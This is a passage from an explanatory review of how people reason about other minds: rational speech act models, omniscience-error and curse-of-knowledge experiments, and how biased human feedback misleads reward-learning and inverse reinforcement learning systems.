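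Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant picked at random, the other four sticks average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is (6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.2. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches long and average 3.5, so the expected average falls to (6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4.0. A judge who expects the contestant to show the most persuasive stick should therefore treat weak evidence for "longer" as evidence against it.

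About two-thirds of the participants (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. On a scale where 50 meant no change of mind, weak evidence moved this group to 34.7, away from the contestant's side. The other 238 stayed at 50.1. When Barnett and colleagues fitted a mixture of pragmatic and literal listeners, the pragmatic model received a weight of 0.99 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

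The second group was not necessarily less rational. Some of its members may have been less attentive, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, but others may have reasoned one step further and expected contestants to hold back their best stick to look fair. The statistical case for the social model is modest. A rival model, in which evidence must pass a minimum strength to count in favour, came within about 3 points on a measure of fit, and the uncertainty on each score was about 9. The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence for the social model, because the rival does not predict it.

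Speakers seem to vary as well. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) applied a general method for modelling limited reasoning to 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a partner. A literal speaker uses whatever words suit the colour on its own, while a pragmatic one might call a purple patch "blue" because a more obviously purple patch is next to it.

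The researchers sorted pairs of players into six groups by how often they won, then estimated how many rounds of RSA reasoning the speakers in each group were doing. The least successful group was best described as entirely literal speakers, and the more successful groups as a mixture of literal and pragmatic ones. Varying α, which sets the amount of random noise, was less informative than varying the number of rounds. The estimated depths plausibly describe the players, but they did little to improve the predictions. Every version of the model identified the colour the speaker meant with an accuracy between 82.7% and 84.0%, and a purely literal model reached 83.3%.

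*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026), a work in progress from May 2026, proposes a more ambitious model, a "bounded pragmatic listener" with three mental limits. The listener reasons only a few steps about why someone would make a claim. The listener also reduces what they know about a source to a rough impression, such as "dodgy", and compares the claim with only a few remembered examples, favouring vivid or often repeated ones. Removing all three limits turns the model into an ordinary RSA listener.

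Madhyastha tested simulated readers on statements that fact-checkers had rated. For 427 claims attributed to someone else, the average error was 0.45 for readers who took the words at face value, 0.51 for readers who reasoned one step about the speaker, and 0.34 for readers who reasoned two steps. If a senator says that scientists reject climate change, the one-step reader treats the senator's word as mild support, while the two-step reader also takes into account why the senator would say it.

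Madhyastha suggests that teaching people to notice who made a claim, but not to question the motive, could make them easier to mislead. This is only a hypothesis about people, because the test compared simulated readers' beliefs with fact-checkers' verdicts. Across all the statements, only the rough impression of the source mattered much, while changing the limit on depth or on remembered examples made almost no difference.

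### Learning preferences from instructions and descriptions

The same mathematics can recover a speaker's preferences. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagine a guide teaching a tourist to pick mushrooms. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features. For example, spots are worth +1, red is worth 0 and blue is worth −2. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spots are worth +1".

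Here the speaker wants to improve the tourist's choices, so the usefulness of a message depends on the rewards it brings. If the tourist will visit H patches of mushrooms after hearing the message, its value is

(1/H) × reward in the patch they can see + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

The speaker again chooses by the noisy-rational rule. The learner then asks which feature values would have led such a speaker to say what they said:

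P(values | message) ∝ S₁(message | values) × P(values)

An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom can mean different things under this formula. If the guide is thinking only about the current patch, the mushroom may just be the best of a poor selection, but if the guide is thinking about many patches, the instruction suggests that spots or redness are good in general. The assumption about how people talk therefore affects what the model infers they value.

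The researchers tested the approach with 99 participants, who acted as guides and produced 2,772 messages. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, as the model predicts. A literal learner earned an average reward of 0.79 in future patches. One that assumed every guide was thinking of a single patch earned 0.83, and one that assumed four patches earned 0.91. A learner given the true number of patches earned 0.93, and one that inferred it from the message earned 0.94.

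Even the learners with a fixed assumption beat the literal one, so a model of a person can be useful without being exactly right, but a wrong model can also do harm. In a companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers who cared only about the current patch. A learner that assumed the speakers were thinking further ahead overgeneralised from their messages and did worse than a literal learner.

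The human guides also departed from the model. It predicts that guides will exaggerate when this leads to better choices, for instance by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly gave the true value instead. Sumers and colleagues point out that a learner that expects this honesty could draw stronger conclusions from what people say.

### Does α already allow for imperfect speakers?

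A defender of RSA models could reply that they have never assumed perfect speakers, since α is there to account for imperfection. That is true of some imperfections. When the objects are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's rule can be rewritten as

S₁(word | object) ∝ truth × (1 / number of objects the word fits)^α × exp(−α × cost)

where truth is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 if it doesn't. Lowering α makes the speaker less careful about being informative and saving effort. It has no effect on the first term, so for any α above zero the speaker never says anything false. Nor does it change the speaker's count of the objects that a word fits, which always matches what the listener can see.

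A speaker who names the colour every time, out of habit, says "blue" for both the blue square and the blue circle, so the listener can't tell from the word which one they mean. A listener who assumes α = 4 will still treat "blue" as favouring the square by 8.5 to 1, and, as in the café example, more evidence of the same kind will increase their false confidence. Setting α to zero would prevent this mistake, but the listener would then miss hints from speakers who choose their words carefully.

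A mistaken view of what the listener knows is harder to repair. In another invented example, a guide can tell a tourist one true and useful thing about mushrooms. For a tourist who knows neither fact, hearing that spots are good is worth 1 unit, and hearing that blue mushrooms are poisonous is worth 2. The tourist thinks blue mushrooms are equally likely to be poisonous or harmless, and if they are harmless, the guide can only talk about spots. They are in fact poisonous, but the guide makes an omniscience error by assuming, without evidence, that the tourist already knows this, and so mentions the spots.

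A tourist who trusts the standard model will infer that a guide who knew blue mushrooms were poisonous would almost certainly have warned them. With α = 3, the value that best fit the participants in the mushroom experiment, such a guide would mention spots instead with a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 0.05. The tourist therefore becomes 95% sure that blue mushrooms are harmless. The tourist would be 79% sure with α = 1, and still 67% sure with α = 0, because a guide who chose between the two facts at random would have given the warning half the time.

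Modelling the mistake itself helps. If the tourist knows that this guide takes the danger for granted, the tourist learns nothing about blue mushrooms from the remark about spots, and correctly stays at 50%. If the tourist thinks there is an even chance that the guide is like this, and otherwise assumes α = 3, the probability that blue mushrooms are harmless is about 66%. As with the walker's false belief about café A, the answer depends heavily on how common the mistake is, which the tourist can't learn from the remark.

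## Do adults reason correctly about what other people know and believe?

Adults usually judge correctly what other people know, but they also make systematic errors, often by crediting others with knowledge they could not have. It is hard to say how often this happens. In one series of similar puzzles, between 13% and 50% of answers contained such an error, depending on what the puzzle said and how participants had to respond.

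The guide who leaves out the warning about blue mushrooms makes an omniscience error. The term comes from *Omniscience errors in mental state reasoning* (2023), a conference paper by Branden Bio and Sangeet Khemlani of the US Naval Research Laboratory. In one of its examples, Alia knows that if it is rainy, the café is closed. It is rainy. When asked what follows from statements like these, many people said that Alia knows the café is closed, even though nothing in the puzzle shows that she knows it is rainy.

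### Keeping track of other minds

In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani (2026) propose a theory of how people solve such problems and why they sometimes fail. It builds on mental model theory, which holds that people reason by imagining situations that fit what they have heard. Suppose someone learns that if there is an ace in the deck, there is also a queen. Most people imagine a deck with both cards and put off thinking about other possibilities. If they then hear that there is an ace, they only have to check the imagined deck to conclude that there is a queen. If they hear instead that there is no queen, they have to imagine a different deck before they can conclude that there is no ace. In earlier research, people accepted this second conclusion only 74% of the time.

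Bio and Khemlani suggest that people reason about minds by tagging each situation they imagine with whose mind it belongs to and whether that person knows it or merely believes it. People then combine the situations that carry the same person's tag and check what follows. For example, suppose Toni knows that if there is an ace, there is a queen, and Olga knows that there is an ace. Neither can work out that there is a queen. If Olga tells Toni about the ace, Toni can work it out, but Olga still can't. If Olga only suspects that there is an ace and says so, Toni should end up believing that there is a queen, but not knowing it.

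Knowledge and belief also differ in the alternatives they leave open. If Ari knows that the meeting is on Wednesday or Thursday, we can rule out Monday. If Ari only believes this, the meeting could still be on Monday or any other day. According to the theory, beliefs are harder to reason about than knowledge because there are more possibilities to consider.

The omniscience error comes from a shortcut. Suppose we learn that there is an ace in the deck, and that Toni knows that if there is an ace, there is also a queen. To reason correctly, we need one mental picture of the deck and another of what Toni knows. It takes less effort to add the ace to the picture of what Toni knows. That picture then contains a queen, so we conclude that Toni knows about the queen. The deck does contain a queen, but Toni may not know that, because Toni may not know about the ace.

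Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, shows exactly what is missing. Let K(P) mean "Toni knows P". Then

K(ace → queen) and K(ace) together imply K(queen)

K(ace → queen) and ace together imply only queen

The second line holds because anything a person knows must be true, so if there is an ace, there is a queen. To conclude K(queen), we would also need K(ace), but we aren't told that Toni knows about the ace.

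### The password problems

In the main experiments, participants read about students on a scavenger hunt in a school. In one problem Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if a globe is in the library, the password is "pear". A globe is in the library. The correct conclusion is that the password is "pear". Anyone who concludes that Taylor knows the password has made an omniscience error, because Taylor can't get into the library to see the globe.

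Some problems placed the student in the open library, in the same room as the globe. Half of the problems used "believes" instead of "knows". Half also required participants to reason backwards, inferring that the globe was absent from the fact that the password was not "pear".

Participants built their answers by clicking on words and phrases, including "knows" and "believes", or chose "nothing follows". Bio and Khemlani ran five versions of the experiment and analysed the answers of 240 people, 43 to 55 in each version.

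| Version | What changed | Omniscience errors, all problems | Omniscience errors, no access to the evidence | Correct answers, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Original problems | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 1b | Puzzle says "understands" or "thinks", but the answer buttons still say "knows" and "believes" | 50% | 46% | 28% |
| 1c | "You discover that" comes before the final fact | 39% | 34% | 33% |
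| 1d | Puzzle says that "you" know the final fact and the student does not | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| 1e | As 1d, but asks what "you" or the student can conclude | 17% | 17% | 57% |

The figures for all problems overstate how often people reasoned badly. Bio and Khemlani counted an answer as an omniscience error whenever it named the student together with "knows" or "believes", even if the student was standing in the open library, because participants were never told that the student had seen the globe. But most of us would assume that someone in a room with a globe can see it, and the food-truck model includes the same assumption about anything in a person's line of sight. In version 1a, participants gave such answers in 54% of the problems where the student had access to the evidence and 33% of those where the student did not. The second figure is the better estimate of the error, and the difference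 shows that participants paid some attention to where the student was.

The later versions test other explanations for the errors. Participants made just as many errors in 1b, where they couldn't copy the verb from the puzzle, as in 1a, where they could. They might also have thought that the student was the one who had learned the final fact. The wording of 1c made this less likely, and 1d ruled it out by stating, for example, that "you" knew about the globe and Ari did not. The error rate fell, but a little over half of the participants in each of the last two versions still made the error at least once.

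In 1e, participants made more errors when asked what the student could conclude (21%) than when asked what they themselves could conclude (13%). This may be because people asked about Ari tend to start their answer with "Ari", which makes it easy to continue with "knows that the password is pear".

This points to a problem with the buttons, which suggested words that participants might not have thought of. Bio and Khemlani therefore ran the original problems again with 55 new people, who typed their own answers. Omniscience errors fell to 13% of answers, with 22% on the simpler problems and 5% on those that required reasoning backwards.

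The buttons evidently contributed a lot to the original rate, but 13% may understate how often people made the mistake. Someone who types "the password is pear" gives no sign of whether they think Taylor knows it, and only about 18% of the typed answers mentioned knowledge or belief. Oddly, access to the evidence made no detectable difference to the typed errors. If participants had been making a reasonable guess about what the student could see, they should have made that guess more often when the student was in the library.

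Inattention is harder to rule out. All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and almost a third of those in Experiments 1b and 1d failed the attention checks. Bio and Khemlani excluded these people, but nonsensical sentences still made up 16% of the remaining answers in 1d. They compared the error rates with a chance rate close to zero, because someone clicking at random would almost never produce a sentence. But a careless participant is more likely to build the first sensible sentence that comes to mind, and the buttons allowed only a few of those.

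Bio and Khemlani concede that errors in reasoning about minds may be very rare in daily life, since people could hardly communicate if they were very common. They also suggest that adults may learn to catch and correct them, particularly when the consequences are serious. The experiments give good evidence that the error exists, but the error rates depend so much on the wording and the method of answering that we can't apply them to ordinary conversation.

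### Beliefs about beliefs

Participants in the same series handled many other problems well. In one experiment, 45 people learned that Sammy knows it's July and knows that if it's July, the animal near the trees is a fox. In 77% of their answers, they said Sammy knows it's a fox. When "believes" replaced one or both uses of "knows", they said only that Sammy believes it's a fox in at least 76% of their answers.

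Another 54 people combined what they read with general knowledge, as the theory predicts. For example, if Devon knows that something is a warthog, it must be an animal. Participants accepted 80% of conclusions like this, but fewer than 44% when the puzzle said "believes" instead of "knows", or when general knowledge didn't help, as in "if it's cloudy, then it's a warthog".

Participants did worse on problems about what one person thinks another person thinks. In one problem, Amari believes that Riley believes an animal is a buzzard, and 69% of the 36 participants wrongly said it follows that Amari believes this too. When told that Amari believes Riley knows the animal is a buzzard, 81% concluded that it was one, although Amari might be wrong about Riley.

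Guessing would produce 50% agreement, since the only answers were "yes" and "no". The 69% figure is also less convincing because exactly the same share said that Amari believes it is a buzzard when Amari believes that Riley *knows* it is one, and in that case the conclusion is reasonable. Participants may have assumed that the two visitors shared an opinion, or they may have tended to say "yes" without working out the answer. The judgements about whether the animal really was a buzzard are more convincing because they changed with the wording. Agreement fell from 81% to 56% when the puzzle said that Amari believes Riley *believes* it.

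### Objects the speaker cannot see

Results from puzzles about passwords may not apply to conversation, where people have practice and can see who they are talking to. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) studied a game in which two players sat on opposite sides of a four-by-four grid of everyday objects. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think and want.) One player, the director, told the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some compartments were closed on the director's side, so the participant could see a few objects that the director could not.

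In one round, both players could see a cassette, but only the participant could see a roll of sticky tape. When the director asked for "the tape", the participant should have moved the cassette, since the director didn't know that the roll was there. Participants tried to move the object hidden from the director in 30% of such cases, and 71% of participants did so at least once in four attempts. When the hidden object didn't fit the director's words, nobody tried to move it.

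In Keysar's experiment, the director worked with the researchers and followed a script. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, argue that the script caused many of the errors. They ran the game online with pairs of ordinary participants. With the original wording, the person following instructions chose the hidden object in 43% of cases. When directors could use their own words, the figure fell to 24%, or 10% if the two hardest pairs of objects (two hairbrushes and two erasers) were excluded.

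Directors were more precise when they chose their own words. Twenty independent judges rated the scripted words as fitting the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, and the directors' own words as fitting the intended object much better. According to Hawkins and Goodman, listeners expect speakers who know that some objects are hidden to be precise, so they choose whichever object fits the words best and make mistakes only when the speaker is unusually vague.

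This makes the error easier to understand, but it is still an error. A director who doesn't know about the roll of tape can't be asking for it, however vague the request, so a listener who kept this in mind would give the roll a probability of zero. Hawkins and Goodman describe a way for listeners to save effort. If speakers usually choose words that fit only the object they mean, listeners seldom need to check what the speaker can see.

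Rubio Fernandez (2017) also points out that Keysar and colleagues adapted the game from an older task in which adults made "virtually no errors". How often people forget what a speaker can't see depends heavily on the task, as it did in the password experiments.

### The curse of knowledge

A third line of research tests whether people can set aside their own knowledge when predicting what someone else will do. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom told participants about Vicki, who puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that a red container stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

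Vicki thinks the violin is in the blue container, so knowing where it really is should not change participants' predictions about where she will look. But participants who knew it was in the red container gave an average probability of 34% that she would look there, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had moved. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container that stood somewhere else had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge of an object's location distorts their predictions when the other person might plausibly look there.

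Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller than Birch and Bloom found. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the study seven times with 3,074 people in all. Their combined estimate of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.20, compared with 0.47 from Birch and Bloom's figures. In percentage points, the effect is roughly 5 instead of 11. A researcher would need 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

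Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the difference always comes from participants' own knowledge. In one experiment, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container rated the *red* one at 31%, compared with 22% among those who didn't know where the violin was. Knowing the violin's location gave them no reason to favour the red container, so something else must have raised the ratings, perhaps the effort of keeping two locations in mind.

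Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, obtained an intermediate estimate of the bias from three experiments with 1,308 people. The effect size (d) was 0.31 after the ratings were transformed, and 0.39 on the untransformed ratings that the earlier studies had used. In the largest experiment, people who knew where a ball was gave a 40% chance that someone looking for it would search there, compared with 29% among people who didn't know. The gap was about the same size when a dog was looking for the ball.

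The effect is an average, so it doesn't mean that adults generally fail to understand false beliefs. Even in Birch and Bloom's study, participants who knew where the violin was gave the blue container, the correct answer, a probability of 59%. But they shifted some probability towards what they themselves knew.

### Watching someone who is still searching

These studies rarely asked participants to infer a goal, which is the main task in inverse planning. In *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) asked participants to infer a goal in a maze. They suspected that asking participants to rate every possible desire, as earlier studies had done, made them reason more carefully than people normally do.

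The 185 participants watched recordings of four players in mazes with four exits, each leading to a destination of a different colour. Two players knew from the start which destination lay behind each exit. The other two had to find out by moving until an exit came into view. Participants could always see the destinations and had been told in the instructions that some players could not. At several points, participants had to say which destination the player wanted or answer that they didn't know.

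Participants strongly favoured the destination behind the nearest exit. They also tended to overlook the possibility that the player was still searching. For example, one player had turned away from two exits, which showed they hadn't known what was there. When this player then moved towards the red destination, participants tended to conclude that the player wanted red, although the player may only have been going to look.

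A second group first answered whether the player knew what was behind the exits. This made them more cautious, and they said they didn't know the player's goal 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% in the first group. But the share who thought the player lacked this knowledge never rose above 55%, and it soon fell when the player headed for another exit.

Pöppel and Kopp compared these answers with three models, all of which used the noisy-rational rule. The first assumed that every player knew all the destinations, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the first group's answers. The second assumed that players had to discover the destinations, and its correlation was 0.40. This overall comparison is unfair to the second model because two of the players did know the destinations. But the second model also did worse in the two recordings where the player had to search, with correlations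 of 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.95 and 0.85 for the first model.

The third model represents an observer who keeps a single guess in mind. The observer's first guess is more likely to be a nearby exit, and the observer tends to replace a guess when the player's movements don't fit it. This model reached 0.94, but its advantage is limited to averages. It matched about two of each participant's answers per recording, while the model that assumed full knowledge matched about four.

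Some participants may have misunderstood the question and said where the player was heading at that moment. Pöppel and Kopp tried to prevent this by asking which destination the player wanted to reach "after leaving the maze", but they acknowledge they can't be sure this wording worked. If they are right about the effect of asking for ratings, the close match between people and the food-truck model partly reflects the way Baker and colleagues asked their questions.

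### Do rational models ignore these errors?

Bio and Khemlani object that many accounts of reasoning and communication, including the food-truck and RSA models, assume that adults reason optimally about minds. This is largely true of the standard equations. The observer in the food-truck model never forgets what the student can't see, and the basic RSA speaker is never wrong about what the listener can see.

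A common defence is that such models describe the problem the mind has to solve and what a good solution would be, not the steps people go through. Psychologists call the first kind of description computational and the second algorithmic. Bio and Khemlani acknowledge that Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez meant their model of speakers and listeners to explain how people's inferences can resemble those of rational communicators, not to describe the mental process that produces them.

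The computational-level defence works against the objection that nobody applies Bayes' rule in their head while listening to a friend. It helps less when people give the wrong answer, because a computational-level model still predicts answers. If Taylor can't see the globe, a rational observer has no grounds for saying that Taylor knows the password. When participants say so anyway, the model's prediction is wrong, however they reached their answer. A defender can reply that the model is meant to capture what people do when they reason well, but then it can't also be used to work out how often people reason well.

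Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue more broadly that theory of mind researchers have concentrated on whether people can reason about minds, usually testing them in conditions that favour success, and have neglected how people perform.

A rational model can also produce errors if it limits how much an observer can take in. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) does this with a simple game. An item goes into one of three boxes, and there is a 20% chance that the actor sees which one. There is then a 5% chance that the item moves to a randomly chosen box, possibly the same one, without the actor noticing. The actor chooses a box, hoping to find the item, and an observer tries to predict the choice.

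The observer already knows where the item is now. Predicting the choice perfectly would also require knowing whether the actor saw the item go in, whether it moved afterwards and where it was at first, but the observer can take in only a limited amount of this. The best policy is the one that solves

maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

X stands for the three facts, Z for what the observer retains about them, S for the item's current location and Y for the actor's choice. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. The observer should therefore retain whatever most improves a prediction of the actor's choice based on the item's location, without exceeding the capacity C.

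With a capacity of 1, the observer predicts well in every situation. With a capacity of 0.5, the best policy is to track only whether the actor knows where the item is. This observer expects an actor who knows to go to the item and anyone else to choose more or less at random. The policy rarely fails, because only about one actor in 150 has a false belief in this game (0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3).

When the policy fails, it treats people with false beliefs as having no belief at all. It also fails if the item leaves its box and comes back. The actor will look in the right place, but the observer no longer treats them as knowing where the item is and expects a random choice. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make similar mistakes. These observers credit others with too little knowledge, which is the opposite of an omniscience error. The model therefore doesn't explain the password problems, but it does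 show how a systematic error can be part of the best available policy.

An observer with no capacity comes closer to showing the curse of knowledge. This observer knows only where the item is and has to make the same prediction about every actor. Ignoring occasional slips, actors go to the item's box 46% of the time and to each of the other boxes 27% of the time, because some know where the item is and most of the rest are guessing. An observer who relies on these averages will overestimate the chance that someone with a false belief looks in the right place, as people did with Vicki. The comparison is loose, because adults clearly take in something about what others have seen.

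Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that adults are more like their high-capacity observers, which often track what someone knows by default and work out a belief only when they need to. In support, they cite studies in which people answered questions about what someone knows at least as quickly as questions about what that person believes. If adults reasoned only about beliefs, questions about knowledge should take longer to answer, because adults would have to work out the belief and then check whether it was true.

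### Observers, speakers and actors

Participants in most of these experiments were observers who read about Taylor, predicted where Vicki would look or watched someone in a maze. In the hidden-objects game, they interpreted another person's words. The findings are therefore direct evidence against the claim that observers always reason well about what others know.

These errors also matter directly for speakers, who have to judge what their listeners know before deciding what to say, but there is less evidence about how often speakers make them. The directors who chose their own words in Hawkins and Goodman's game did rather well, adding detail that made misunderstandings less likely. However, the game reminded them that the other player could see different objects. A guide talking to tourists has no such reminder, so omniscience errors may be more common in that setting, but none of these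 studies measured this.

The findings apply to actors only when their actions depend on judging what someone else knows or believes. Someone choosing a café for a solitary lunch may plan badly or forget the opening hours, but experiments on passwords and violins don't measure how often this happens. The findings do apply to an employee who notices a fault in a machine and says nothing because she assumes her manager already knows. She may care a great deal about getting it repaired, even though her silence looks like indifference.

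## What does a learner conclude when it treats a systematic error as a choice?

The learner concludes that people want whatever their errors lead to, and more data of the same kind make it more confident. Two examples with invented numbers, one using ratings and one using conversation, show how this happens.

### Illustration: a rater who favours long answers

A rater compares two answers to a question. One is short and correct, and on reflection the rater would value it at 1. The other is long and wrong, and the rater would value it at 0. But length impresses the rater and adds 2 to the long answer's appeal, so the rater chooses as if the answers were worth 1 and 2. With β = 1, the correct answer wins with probability

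1 / (1 + exp(2 − 1)) ≈ 0.27

A noisy-rational learner that does not model the effect of length infers the difference in reward that best explains this 27%, which is log(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. It therefore concludes that the correct answer is worse by one unit, when it is actually better by one unit. If the rater keeps choosing at this rate, the learner's 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to −0.6 after 100 comparisons, and from −1.04 to −0.96 after 10,000.

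As in the café example, changing β would not help, but a rough estimate of the bias would help a lot. A learner that estimates that length adds 1.5 would infer a difference of +0.5, which is too small but has the right sign. It would get the sign wrong only if its estimate were below 1.

Training a chatbot on the inferred reward can make matters worse. A common method multiplies the chatbot's probability of giving each answer by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training, it will give the wrong one 73% of the time with λ = 1, 88% with λ = 0.5 and 99% with λ = 0.2. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the general case by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part can dominate as optimisation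 gets harder. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the learned reward had seemed to predict acceptability well.

A bias may also affect only some questions. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this case when the learner can ask only a limited number of questions. The difficulty depends partly on how common the affected questions are and how strong the bias is. How much response length sways real raters is a separate empirical matter.

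### Illustration: a deadline that the user doesn't mention

The second error is an omniscience error. A user asks an assistant to plan some work, wrongly assumes that it knows about a deadline, and doesn't mention it. The assistant starts with even odds that a deadline exists. It also assumes a rational speaker, who would leave out a real deadline only 10% of the time. A user with no deadline has nothing to mention, so after the user's silence the assistant calculates

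P(deadline | silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose 30% of users assume the assistant already knows about any deadline and so never mention one, while the rest behave as the assistant expects. If there is a deadline, the probability of silence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The correct probability of a deadline given silence is therefore 0.37 / 1.37, or about 27%, three times the assistant's estimate.

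The gap widens in a longer conversation. If the assistant treats each message as a new chance to mention the deadline, its estimate falls to 0.1% after three messages without one. The right figure never falls below 23% (0.3 / 1.3), because users who take the deadline for granted still won't mention it. The 30% is invented, and the password experiments can't provide a real figure.

People can also be wrong about what a machine can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a rater who compares two drives to the same destination. One is short but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and safer. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car turns out to be less skilful, training it on that preference could send it over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues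 also ran a human study and found that changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The usual models of ratings leave these beliefs out, so a learner would mistake the rater's overconfidence in the car for a liking for the cliff road.

### Simulating people with known biases

To measure how much error a wrong human model causes, researchers need to know what people really want, but they can't infer this from real behaviour without assuming a human model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases.

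They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

In words, the value is the expected reward from the best available action, plus the value of the situation it leads to. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

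| Part of the equation | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Noise | Chooses by the noisy-rational rule |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Responds less to each further unit of gain or loss, and weighs losses and gains differently |
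| Adding up rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Myopia (two versions) | Discounts the future too steeply, or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

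A learner that assumed noisy rationality did much worse than one given the person's bias. It could even do worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. With four equally likely candidates, a learner with no evidence has a loss of −log(0.25), or about 1.4. A learner that assigns the true candidate a probability of only 2% has a loss of 3.9.

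One simulated environment shows how the confidence arises. A person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. Someone who plans only four steps ahead doesn't consider the larger reward and goes to the nearer one. A noisy-rational learner infers that the two rewards must be worth almost the same, since otherwise the person would have walked further.

A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that assumed the wrong one of the two versions of myopia. Those versions are similar, however, and Chan and colleagues did not report what happens when a learner assumes, say, myopia when the actual bias is optimism.

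### How a bias can reveal a preference

Chan and colleagues found that biased people were sometimes easier to learn from than perfect planners, provided the learner had the right human model. Given enough data, this was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except prospect bias.

A perfect planner may behave the same way whatever they want. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. A learner that knew how far ahead these shorter-sighted drivers planned could therefore infer something about their goals from the manoeuvre. Guessing among the four candidate reward functions would give the true one a probability of 25%. Based on the log losses, the learner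 typically gave it about 50% for the driver who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven.

Random slips can be informative in the same way. Someone who always takes the better of two options makes the same choice whether it is better by 0.1 units or by 2. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes it 52% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the frequency shows how strongly they prefer it. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfect choices reveal nothing about the reward, while noisy choices, seen often enough, identify it completely.

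This does not show that people's actual biases are helpful, because the main comparison used each type of bias at its most informative strength, which may not be realistic. For the illusion of control, the most informative setting described people who think they have hardly any control, which is the opposite of the illusion. A learner also needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

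### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Simulations can test only the cases that researchers think of. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in a human model are harmless whatever the person's rewards are. Their learner has unlimited data, so it has the exact frequency with which the person takes each action in each situation. It finds a reward function that would produce this behaviour under its human model.

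They used two tests of success. The weaker test requires the inferred reward and the true reward to have the same best plans, where a plan is a rule for what to do in every situation. The stricter test requires both rewards to rank all possible plans in the same order.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour fails both tests if its model is wrong in any way. It has to treat a mistake, such as the driver always missing a shortcut, as optimal.

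The noisy-rational model passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. It fails that test when the person's most frequent choice is a mistake, as with the rater who picks the long, wrong answer 73% of the time. The model passes the stricter test only if nothing about it is wrong except its value of β.

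A wrong β does no harm here because behaviour under the noisy-rational rule depends only on β multiplied by reward. If a person has β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 2, the learner will infer rewards half their true size, which leaves their ranking unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact but also requires the rescaled reward to lie within the range the learner considers.

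### Why a wrong β still matters in practice

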